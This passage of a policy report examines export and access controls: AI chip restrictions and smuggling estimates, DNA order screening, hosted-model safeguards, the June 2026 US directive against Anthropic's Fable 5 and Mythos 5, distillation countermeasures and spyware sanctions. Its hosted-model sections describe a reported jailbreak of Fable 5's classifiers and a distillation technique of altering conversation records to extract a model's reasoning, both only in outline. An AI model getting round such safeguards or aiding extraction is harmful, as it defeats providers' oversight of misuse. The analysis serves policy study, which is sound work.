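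One case gives a rough upper limit on the delay that trade controls caused. In 1993 Russia cancelled a transfer of rocket engine technology to India under American pressure based on the missile regime's rules. India first flew its own engine of this type successfully in January 2014, so the cancellation delayed it by at most about two decades. The true delay was probably much shorter, because Indian engineers would also have needed years to master the Russian technology, and because Russia still sold India complete engines, which made developing its own less urgent.

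### AI chip controls since 2022

The largest recent test of export controls began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The stated aim of the 2022 rules and the 2023 revisions was to limit China's ability both to buy such chips and to make them (Bureau of Industry and Security).

Nvidia responded by designing chips for the Chinese market that fell just below the limits. In October 2023, BIS changed the limits and extended the controls to overseas companies with headquarters in China. Nvidia then produced the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under a new limit of 2,400. The H20 was slow at training models but good at running them. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for them too, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).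 The United States lifted the restriction in July, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases.

By December 2026 the controls had three main parts:

- **Top chips.** The United States bars sales to China of Nvidia's newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin.
- **Older chips.** Chinese companies can get H200s under licence in principle, but Nvidia has stopped supplying them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and announced on 17 November that shipments had ended. It gave no reason.
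- **Chips in other countries.** A rule in force since 19 November covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, as well as chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion.

Before November, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it couldn't buy. BIS had advised that export law didn't cover a firm providing computing capacity, because the firm ships nothing to its customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), said that a chip could sit in Malaysia in full compliance "while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

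Under the new rule, whether a supplier needs a licence to export the chips depends on who will use them. It needs one if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which is consistent with the H200's 15,800 TPP. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or may lose access to future exports.

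The supplier has to collect records of how the data centre checks its customers' owners. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a data centre does not provide enough information, that is a warning sign the supplier must resolve before shipping. The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers years after buying the chips. The rule may be challenged in court. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought the existing law insufficient.

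Sales of these chips now need a licence in five countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the sale, so the change mainly affects local and Chinese buyers.

### How many chips were smuggled

Researchers estimate chip smuggling in H100-equivalents, which express the computing power of different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

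Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. From the export side, it added up alleged cases of diversion, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and divided by the share of smuggling it thought journalists and investigators had found. From the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the quantity each might sell. The results were reasonably close, at about 530,000 and 700,000, although some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

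The smuggling estimate depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI used a central value of 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text treats anything from 10% to 80% as plausible, though a note gives 60% as the upper end. With the same evidence, the estimate would be eight times as high at 10% as at 80%. Two unproven cases, involving Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, also account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of alleged diversions.

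| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria, for ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | "Recent years" | Hardware using over 1.5 gigawatts | Not given |

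CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives the range for 2024. Part of its evidence was 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable because sellers can exaggerate.

The consultancy SemiAnalysis has the highest estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts it from power into as many as 1.5 million chips by assuming that each chip uses a kilowatt. Servers also need power for networking and cooling, so the number of chips would be smaller if SemiAnalysis's estimate covers the power used by whole data centres.

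Official trade records suggest large-scale chip smuggling through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Some of the gap may arise because the two countries record goods in transit differently. Records that name specific chips show much smaller amounts. The nonprofit C4ADS traced $13.4 million of chips through South-East Asia and India between 2022 and 2025, and a few million dollars' worth bought through Chinese research institutions (Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*). C4ADS counted only records that named the chip, and smugglers have good reason to leave the name out.

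### The main prosecutions

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, over about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They did not charge Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme much like Khan's, in which a company in South-East Asia ordered the servers, Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan shipped them to it, and brokers sent most of them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. One broker has pleaded guilty and Liaw denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

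In a separate case, Taiwanese authorities have accused nine people of arranging to export 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The paperwork listed Japan as the destination, but 74 of the servers allegedly reached China. The US government says it has charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration (Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*).

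The Megaspeed case shows how slowly enforcement can work. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June 2025, the same month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The government didn't add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*, and no charges had followed by early December. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. But investigators may have needed the time, because the missing chips don't by themselves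 prove smuggling to China.

Prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia, as a witness rather than a suspect. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers on 1 December that the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them (The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*). A seller that asks few questions may truthfully say it did not know about diversion. The November rule is meant to address this by treating missing customer information as a warning sign.

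### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

The clearest effect is on manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can't get the most advanced equipment and has struggled to move beyond the 7-nanometre generation of chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The article argues for keeping the controls, but its assumptions are very generous to Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips. It assumes that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. In a November 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

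Chinese buyers' behavior also suggests that the controls hurt. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the maker's price, and buyers would probably not pay that if Huawei's chips were as good. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

Chinese developers have kept releasing models only months behind the American leaders, partly because they could still use American chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined published weights from DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers and found numerical traces of training on Blackwell chips. Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that this doesn't show anyone broke the law, because the developers could have rented the chips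 abroad. But it suggests that the ban on Blackwell sales did not stop the most important laboratories from using the chips.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* concludes that controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Huang has long argued that the controls help Chinese competitors by giving them a protected market. Huawei has said that its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. However, China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls can't explain all of its effort.

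The United States also loosened the controls while trying to enforce them. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to House committee data described in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. That is more than Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in two years, although many of the approved chips may never have arrived.

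This evidence is consistent with the controls having made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China without keeping its best developers far behind. Nobody knows whether those developers would have caught up if they had unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. The lag in months is a poor measure of the controls' effect, because distillation, published research and talent also affect it. The November rule may provide a better test, because it could reduce a major source of computing power from a known date. If it works, Chinese releases should slow during 2027, unless smuggling or Huawei replaces the lost computing power.

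### Screening DNA orders

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and an expert reviews any match. The company also confirms that the customer works for a real institution and has a legitimate reason to want the sequence. Both checks matter because a vaccine laboratory may need the same DNA that a terrorist would want. If the customer's answers are unsatisfactory, the company can refuse the order and tell the authorities.

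Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium promise to screen their orders. The consortium has long said that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but only 13 of the 38 companies that Esvelt's team tested were members. Almost all of those 13 failed the test, so membership doesn't guarantee good screening.

Screening costs money and occasionally annoys customers, so sellers who skip it have an advantage unless the law requires every seller to screen. At the beginning of 2026, none of the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU had a general law requiring this.

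| Place | Main instrument | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Framework of 2024, tied to federal research funding | Buyers with federal grants, who would have had to use sellers that screen |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Sellers, if Parliament and the member states adopt it |

In May 2025, shortly before the American framework was due to take full effect, President Trump directed officials to revise it within 90 days as part of an order on pathogen research. The deadline passed without a new version. In July 2025 the administration's AI plan again called for federally funded institutions to use only sellers that screen, and for sellers to share information about suspicious customers. Such conditions would not cover private buyers without grants. Members of Congress have proposed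 bills that would bind sellers directly.

Benchtop machines make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so the manufacturer knows who bought the machine but may not know what the owner later makes with it. The owner could also sell it to someone else. The Australia Group already lists the more capable models for export control. Manufacturers can also build screening into the machine and supply its chemicals only to known customers, which would give them a reason to stay in contact with the owner, somewhat as a provider of hosted access does with its users. In 2023, experts interviewed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, expected these machines to make much longer pieces of DNA within two to five years, so the rules need to be in place before most laboratories own one.

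### What makes a supply point controllable

The goods in these cases differ in four respects that largely decide how well a control can work.

| Goods | Makers | Can buyers replace them? | Can officials see shipments? | Do supplier states agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced chipmaking machines | One | Not yet | Easily | Largely |
| Top AI chips | A few designers, mostly using one manufacturer | Partly, at a higher cost | Often not | Partly |
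| Centrifuge parts | Many workshops | Often | Rarely | Largely, on paper |
| Synthetic DNA | Dozens of companies | Yes, from another seller | The seller can read every order | Not on binding rules |
| Drone electronics | Very many | Yes | Hardly ever | Only partly |

Controls on chipmaking equipment have held better than those on chips, partly because the equipment is harder to smuggle and use. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the machines that print the finest features on chips. Each machine fills dozens of freight containers and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running, so a smuggler couldn't easily hide or use one. The Netherlands has never allowed one to go to China. Traffickers have shipped AI chips, however, in boxes labelled as tea or toys, and Epoch AI's list includes a college student with six chips.

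Buyers who can't get a product have a strong reason to develop it themselves. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of a machine like ASML's, though it had not yet made working chips. If they succeed, the Netherlands and its allies will no longer control the best supply point in the table.

Shared interest is the hardest condition to maintain, because a country that refuses a sale loses business to one that doesn't. Singapore and Malaysia earned a great deal from data centres that served Chinese customers. WilmerHale sees a sign of disagreement even within the US government, because BIS described the November rule as written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

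China can also use export controls. It dominates production of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that manufacturers need for products from chips to ammunition. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States after Washington tightened its chip controls, then suspended the ban in 2025 as part of a trade truce. The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* points out that the suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, so Beijing could retaliate for the new rule by letting the suspension expire.

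## Instruments for commercial services and hosted AI

Unlike many sellers of goods, a company that sells a service deals with its customers every time they use it. An AI developer can check who opens an account, give some customers more of a model's abilities than others, watch what they ask for, close their accounts and withdraw the model altogether. Someone who publishes a file can do none of this afterwards. Governments have therefore tried to control services through the companies that provide them. This is difficult if the company doesn't know who its customers are, as with many AI services, or doesn't want to lose them, as with spyware.

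### How a provider controls a hosted model

Screening at sign-up is weak for a mass-market product because resellers open accounts under false names. AI companies therefore rely heavily on monitoring customers' use. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's use of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Attackers and defenders often ask the same questions about software flaws, so Anthropic blocks ambiguous requests and some that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin unusually wide for Claude Fable 5, the model it released to the public on 9 June 2026. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards.

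A provider can't just ban everyone whose requests the classifier blocks, because when misuse is rare, most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

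The provider of a hosted model can correct a filter's errors after release. Anthropic started Fable 5 with a very broad filter for biology, then spent several weeks rewriting its rules to let more harmless questions through. The company says waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It could risk starting with a crude filter because every customer would get the improved one at the same time.

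### Graded access to models that can hack

Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. The partners, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, can use Mythos 5 to find and test flaws in their software, while Fable 5's classifiers block ordinary customers from doing the same.

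OpenAI also gives users different levels of access. In June 2026, at the US government's request, it released GPT-5.6 Sol first to selected partners the government had approved. OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). In September, it set different levels of access within a single product, GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities. OpenAI said it planned to widen that group and loosen the safeguards for defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

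Organisations outside these programmes still benefit if Microsoft uses Mythos to fix a flaw in Windows. But they can't use Mythos to examine their own networks or the software they wrote, and many of them are among those with the fewest security staff. A provider that must vet every partner will find it easier to admit a large, well-known company than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. Commey's model describes this problem, in which withholding a capability delays scattered defenders more than well-equipped attackers. Nobody has measured how many flaws remain unfixed because the people responsible for fixing them couldn't get access.

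### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government restricted both models in a letter to Anthropic from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says he ordered the company to get a separate licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. "Foreign person" covers people who are neither American citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so the order also applied to some of Anthropic's employees.

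Anthropic could read what its customers typed but had no reliable way to check their nationality, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no specific reason. Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, and the report had reached the government. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, already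 known flaws.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the technique's results. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the marginal risk of what Amazon demonstrated was close to zero. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the results don't rule out that officials feared what else the jailbreak might unlock. The government has not published an assessment that would settle the matter.

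#### How the government lifted it

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that this restored access for about 100 organisations.

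On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos remained restricted because Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government before readmitting its wider group of American and foreign partners. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that, in return for the lifting of controls, the company agreed to deal with security risks proactively and to work with officials on standards for future models. Anthropic also promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models, so they can test the models and their safeguards before broad release.

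The shutdown had affected many people with no connection to the jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, lost access to them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries' cyber capabilities suffered. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June because its developers included Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The claim seems overstated for a model that had been on sale for three days, although a software company can come to depend on a new model quickly.

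Legion argued that the order went beyond what export and emergency-powers law allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the case after the models became available again. As a result, no court ruled on the order.

#### A private letter as an instrument

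The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and the department had used them before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and didn't need to. He denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, according to S&P Global (2026), and said the government had assessed the risk itself.

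Speed is useful if a dangerous product is already on sale. But if the letter is secret and no standard is published, other developers can't know what would lead to the same treatment. Anthropic said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive had called for such a power days before the letter arrived.

An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary alternative, under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model if they don't participate. Since the June letter, developers have therefore been under some pressure to take part, even though the arrangement is formally voluntary.

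Anthropic and several Glasswing partners have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion measures marginal risk. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored very low on it, so an agreed scale might have prevented the shutdown or at least narrowed the disagreement.

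### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The June order depended on the legal claim, untested in court, that letting foreigners use a hosted model counts as exporting it, or as a deemed export if they are inside the United States. But the model stays on a server, and foreign users receive only its answers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology.

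The answer depends partly on what is supposedly being exported. The model's weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories as high as 70%. But their claim that most engineers would be locked out is overstated, because many foreign-born employees are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover.

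Export controls could also apply to individual answers from a hosted model. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, whether a person or a machine writes it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. The questions were straightforward and used no jailbreaks, yet every model produced information that probably fell under military export controls in at least one category. Nobody built anything from the answers, so their accuracy is unknown.

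On this theory the AI company is the exporter, because it decides who gets access and what the model will refuse. The exclusion for published information wouldn't always apply, since an answer written for one customer isn't available to the public. But the theory supports a narrower order than the one Commerce issued. It could justify requiring Anthropic to block certain answers to certain people, whereas Commerce's letter restricted the models themselves, including their use for writing e-mails.

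Commerce therefore probably needs to argue that access alone counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on that argument. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the program's source code.

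The best reply is that customers can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities from its answers. The Harvard essay compares this to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. Distillation is arguably more of a threat than this comparison suggests, given the scale on which Anthropic says Chinese developers have collected Claude's answers. But it requires a large, organised campaign, unlike ordinary uses such as a Canadian programmer asking Claude to fix a bug.

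The letter had other legal weaknesses. It cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. Other laws don't fit well either. The Treasury's sanctions powers can cover cloud services, as its sanctions on Russia do, but they exempt informational materials, which might include a model's answers.

A vote in Congress also suggests that the existing law is uncertain. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill would hardly have been necessary if the law clearly covered such use already, though legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt. Commerce avoided the question in its November rule on rented AI chips by requiring a licence for the chips themselves. In the House Select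 Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman praised the rule for closing a loophole. The same approach would not work for a model that never leaves an American data centre, because there is no similar shipment to license.

If courts did accept that access is an export, the duties could extend well beyond AI developers. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warns that companies might have to stop foreign employees and contractors from using a controlled model even indirectly, for example through an internal tool that forwards questions to it.

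### Whether the directive drove users to open models

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order taught foreign customers not to depend on American AI. They point to three releases in the following weeks, which they say were no coincidence. By their account, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted a new model as free of the risk of export controls.

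The timing supports only part of that claim. Z.ai couldn't have trained such a large model overnight, and CAISI dates the release of the weights to 16 June, so the order could have affected at most the launch date and the advertising. Much the same is true of the other two. The companies evidently thought that fear of losing access would attract customers, but that isn't evidence that customers switched.

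Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite OpenRouter figures showing that Chinese open models' share of its traffic rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before the order, because their article appeared on 1 July. The 60% share reported for August covers open models of all origins but only American requests, so comparing the two figures can't show whether use changed after the order.

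Any immediate effect was also likely to be small, because customers had used Fable for only three days, could still use Anthropic's older models, and got Fable back in less than three weeks. Any increase in the use of open models during July would be hard to attribute to the order, because Moonshot launched Kimi K3 that month. A better test would compare daily use by foreign customers just before 12 June, during the shutdown and after 1 July, but nobody appears to have published such figures.

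A slower effect is more plausible, because a government or bank choosing a supplier for the next ten years may consider a shutdown that an ordinary customer soon forgets. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers around the world to use open models to keep control of their systems. Such supplier decisions will take years to appear in usage data, and price will still influence many of them.

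### Measures against distillation

An AI company can make distillation harder by revealing less in each answer, limiting how much one account can request and looking for groups of accounts that behave alike. In October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from altering conversation records, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning, and separated its models more strictly from one another. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes these changes. Such measures inconvenience honest customers, since some developers have good reasons to edit a conversation or to see how a model reached its answer.

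American developers have pledged to work together against distillation attacks. Sharing information about suspicious accounts helps because a proxy network that loses access to Claude can try GPT next, often with the same internet addresses and payment details. But Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers also buy records of conversations from other people's legitimate accounts. The provider sees only normal use by a customer, because the sale takes place outside its service.

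US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July 2026 and also mentioned the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would create further penalties. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) supports both the bill and the Entity List. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee recommended that the government share more threat information with companies and penalise those that extract models illicitly.

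By mid-October the government had not blacklisted anyone for distillation. BIS added no organisations at all to its blacklist between October 2025 and July 2026. S&P Global, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls this the longest gap since 2008.

Z.ai's record gives some idea of what blacklisting would achieve. Commerce put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, on the grounds that it had helped to modernise China's military. It has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two of the strongest open models. The listing may have made chips more expensive or harder to get, but the company has stayed within months of the leaders. The listing also doesn't prevent anyone from downloading the weights. A financial sanction that cut a company off from American banks would probably do more damage, especially to one like Alibaba that does a lot of business abroad.

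It would also carry more risk. China rejects the accusations and has promised unspecified countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. A loosely worded law could also apply to American developers. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to produce early training data. A penalty for fake accounts and broken contracts would avoid that problem better than one for distillation itself.

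### Sanctions on spyware vendors

Governments have used such penalties against spyware vendors for longer. In November 2021 the United States put two Israeli vendors, NSO Group and Candiru, on the Entity List. It added Intellexa and its sister company Cytrox in July 2023. The Treasury went further in 2024 and imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and several associates and companies. A March 2023 executive order barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens national security or that foreign governments have misused against dissidents.

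In February 2024 the State Department began to refuse visas to people involved in the misuse of spyware, including those who profit from it, and in some cases to their close relatives. It applied the policy to 13 people that April without naming them. A visa ban is harder to escape than a company blacklist because it applies to individuals, who can't change their identity as easily as a company can change its name. The risk of a ban could give engineers who want to work or travel in the United States a good reason to choose another employer, though there is no public evidence of how many have done so.

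The vendors have reacted in different ways:

| Vendor | Pressure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| NSO Group | Entity List, 2021; lawsuits | Cut about 100 jobs in 2022; American investors bought control in 2025 |
| Candiru | Entity List, 2021 | Continued to operate; had already changed its registered name four times |
| QuaDream | Researchers exposed its spyware in April 2023 | Reportedly began to close within days |
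| Intellexa | Entity List, 2023; financial sanctions, 2024 | Its known servers dwindled, then new ones appeared; still active in December 2025 |
| Hacking Team | Hackers published its files in 2015 | A new owner renamed it Memento Labs in 2019; researchers found its newer spyware in use in 2025 |
| Sandvine | Entity List, February 2024 | Agreed to leave 56 countries; removed from the list in October 2024 and later renamed |

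Sandvine, a Canadian company, sold equipment for inspecting internet traffic. It did not sell spyware, but Egypt had used its equipment for censorship and to help infect phones. Sandvine had the most to lose from US restrictions because it also sold to ordinary telephone companies and depended on American technology. Intellexa sells mainly to governments that want its spyware even if the US government disapproves, and its companies are in several countries. QuaDream's closure removed one seller, but its engineers could take their skills to another.

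These cases don't show what the vendors would have sold without sanctions. NSO's troubles suggest that the blacklist hurt it, but the company faced a lawsuit, bad publicity and stricter Israeli export rules at the same time. Researchers can count a vendor's servers, but the count may fall only because the vendor has learned to hide them.

American policy has become less consistent too. In 2025 the immigration agency ICE revived a contract with Paragon, another spyware vendor founded in Israel, and that December the Treasury removed three people linked to Intellexa from its sanctions list. Vendors have less reason to change if they expect the next administration to lift sanctions or buy from them.

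#### The judgment against NSO

Companies can also sue when spyware attacks their products. WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, sued NSO in California in 2019 after NSO's Pegasus spyware had targeted about 1,400 WhatsApp users through WhatsApp's servers. American courts rejected NSO's argument that it deserved immunity because its customers were governments. In December 2024 a federal judge found that NSO had broken American computer-crime law and WhatsApp's terms of use.

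A jury awarded about $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025, but in October the judge cut this to about $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. The ban may matter more than the damages, since NSO had told the court that a ban could put it out of business. NSO appealed.

The case took six years and needed a plaintiff with a lot of money and technical evidence. Apple brought a similar suit in 2021 but dropped it in 2024, partly because it feared that continuing would expose information it used to detect spyware. The judgment also binds only NSO. Other vendors now know that an American court may hold them responsible for what their customers do, but a vendor with no assets or staff in the United States may decide it can ignore such a ruling.

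#### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to agree on how governments and companies should treat commercial hacking tools, without seeking to ban them. In April 2025 more than 20 governments endorsed a code of practice for states. The code asks states to regulate the vendors in their territory, use export controls, buy only from responsible companies and oversee how their own police and intelligence agencies use the tools. It also encourages them to help victims and punish vendors that behave irresponsibly.

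The code is voluntary, and governments that ignore it face no penalties. Israel, home to several of the best-known vendors, was not among the first supporters. But the buying rules could have an effect without Israel, because European governments are valuable customers. If they refused to buy from any vendor that also sells to abusive governments, the vendor would have to choose between the two groups of customers. European governments would then need to find out who a vendor's other customers are, which vendors usually keep secret. They would also have to give up a tool their own police may want.
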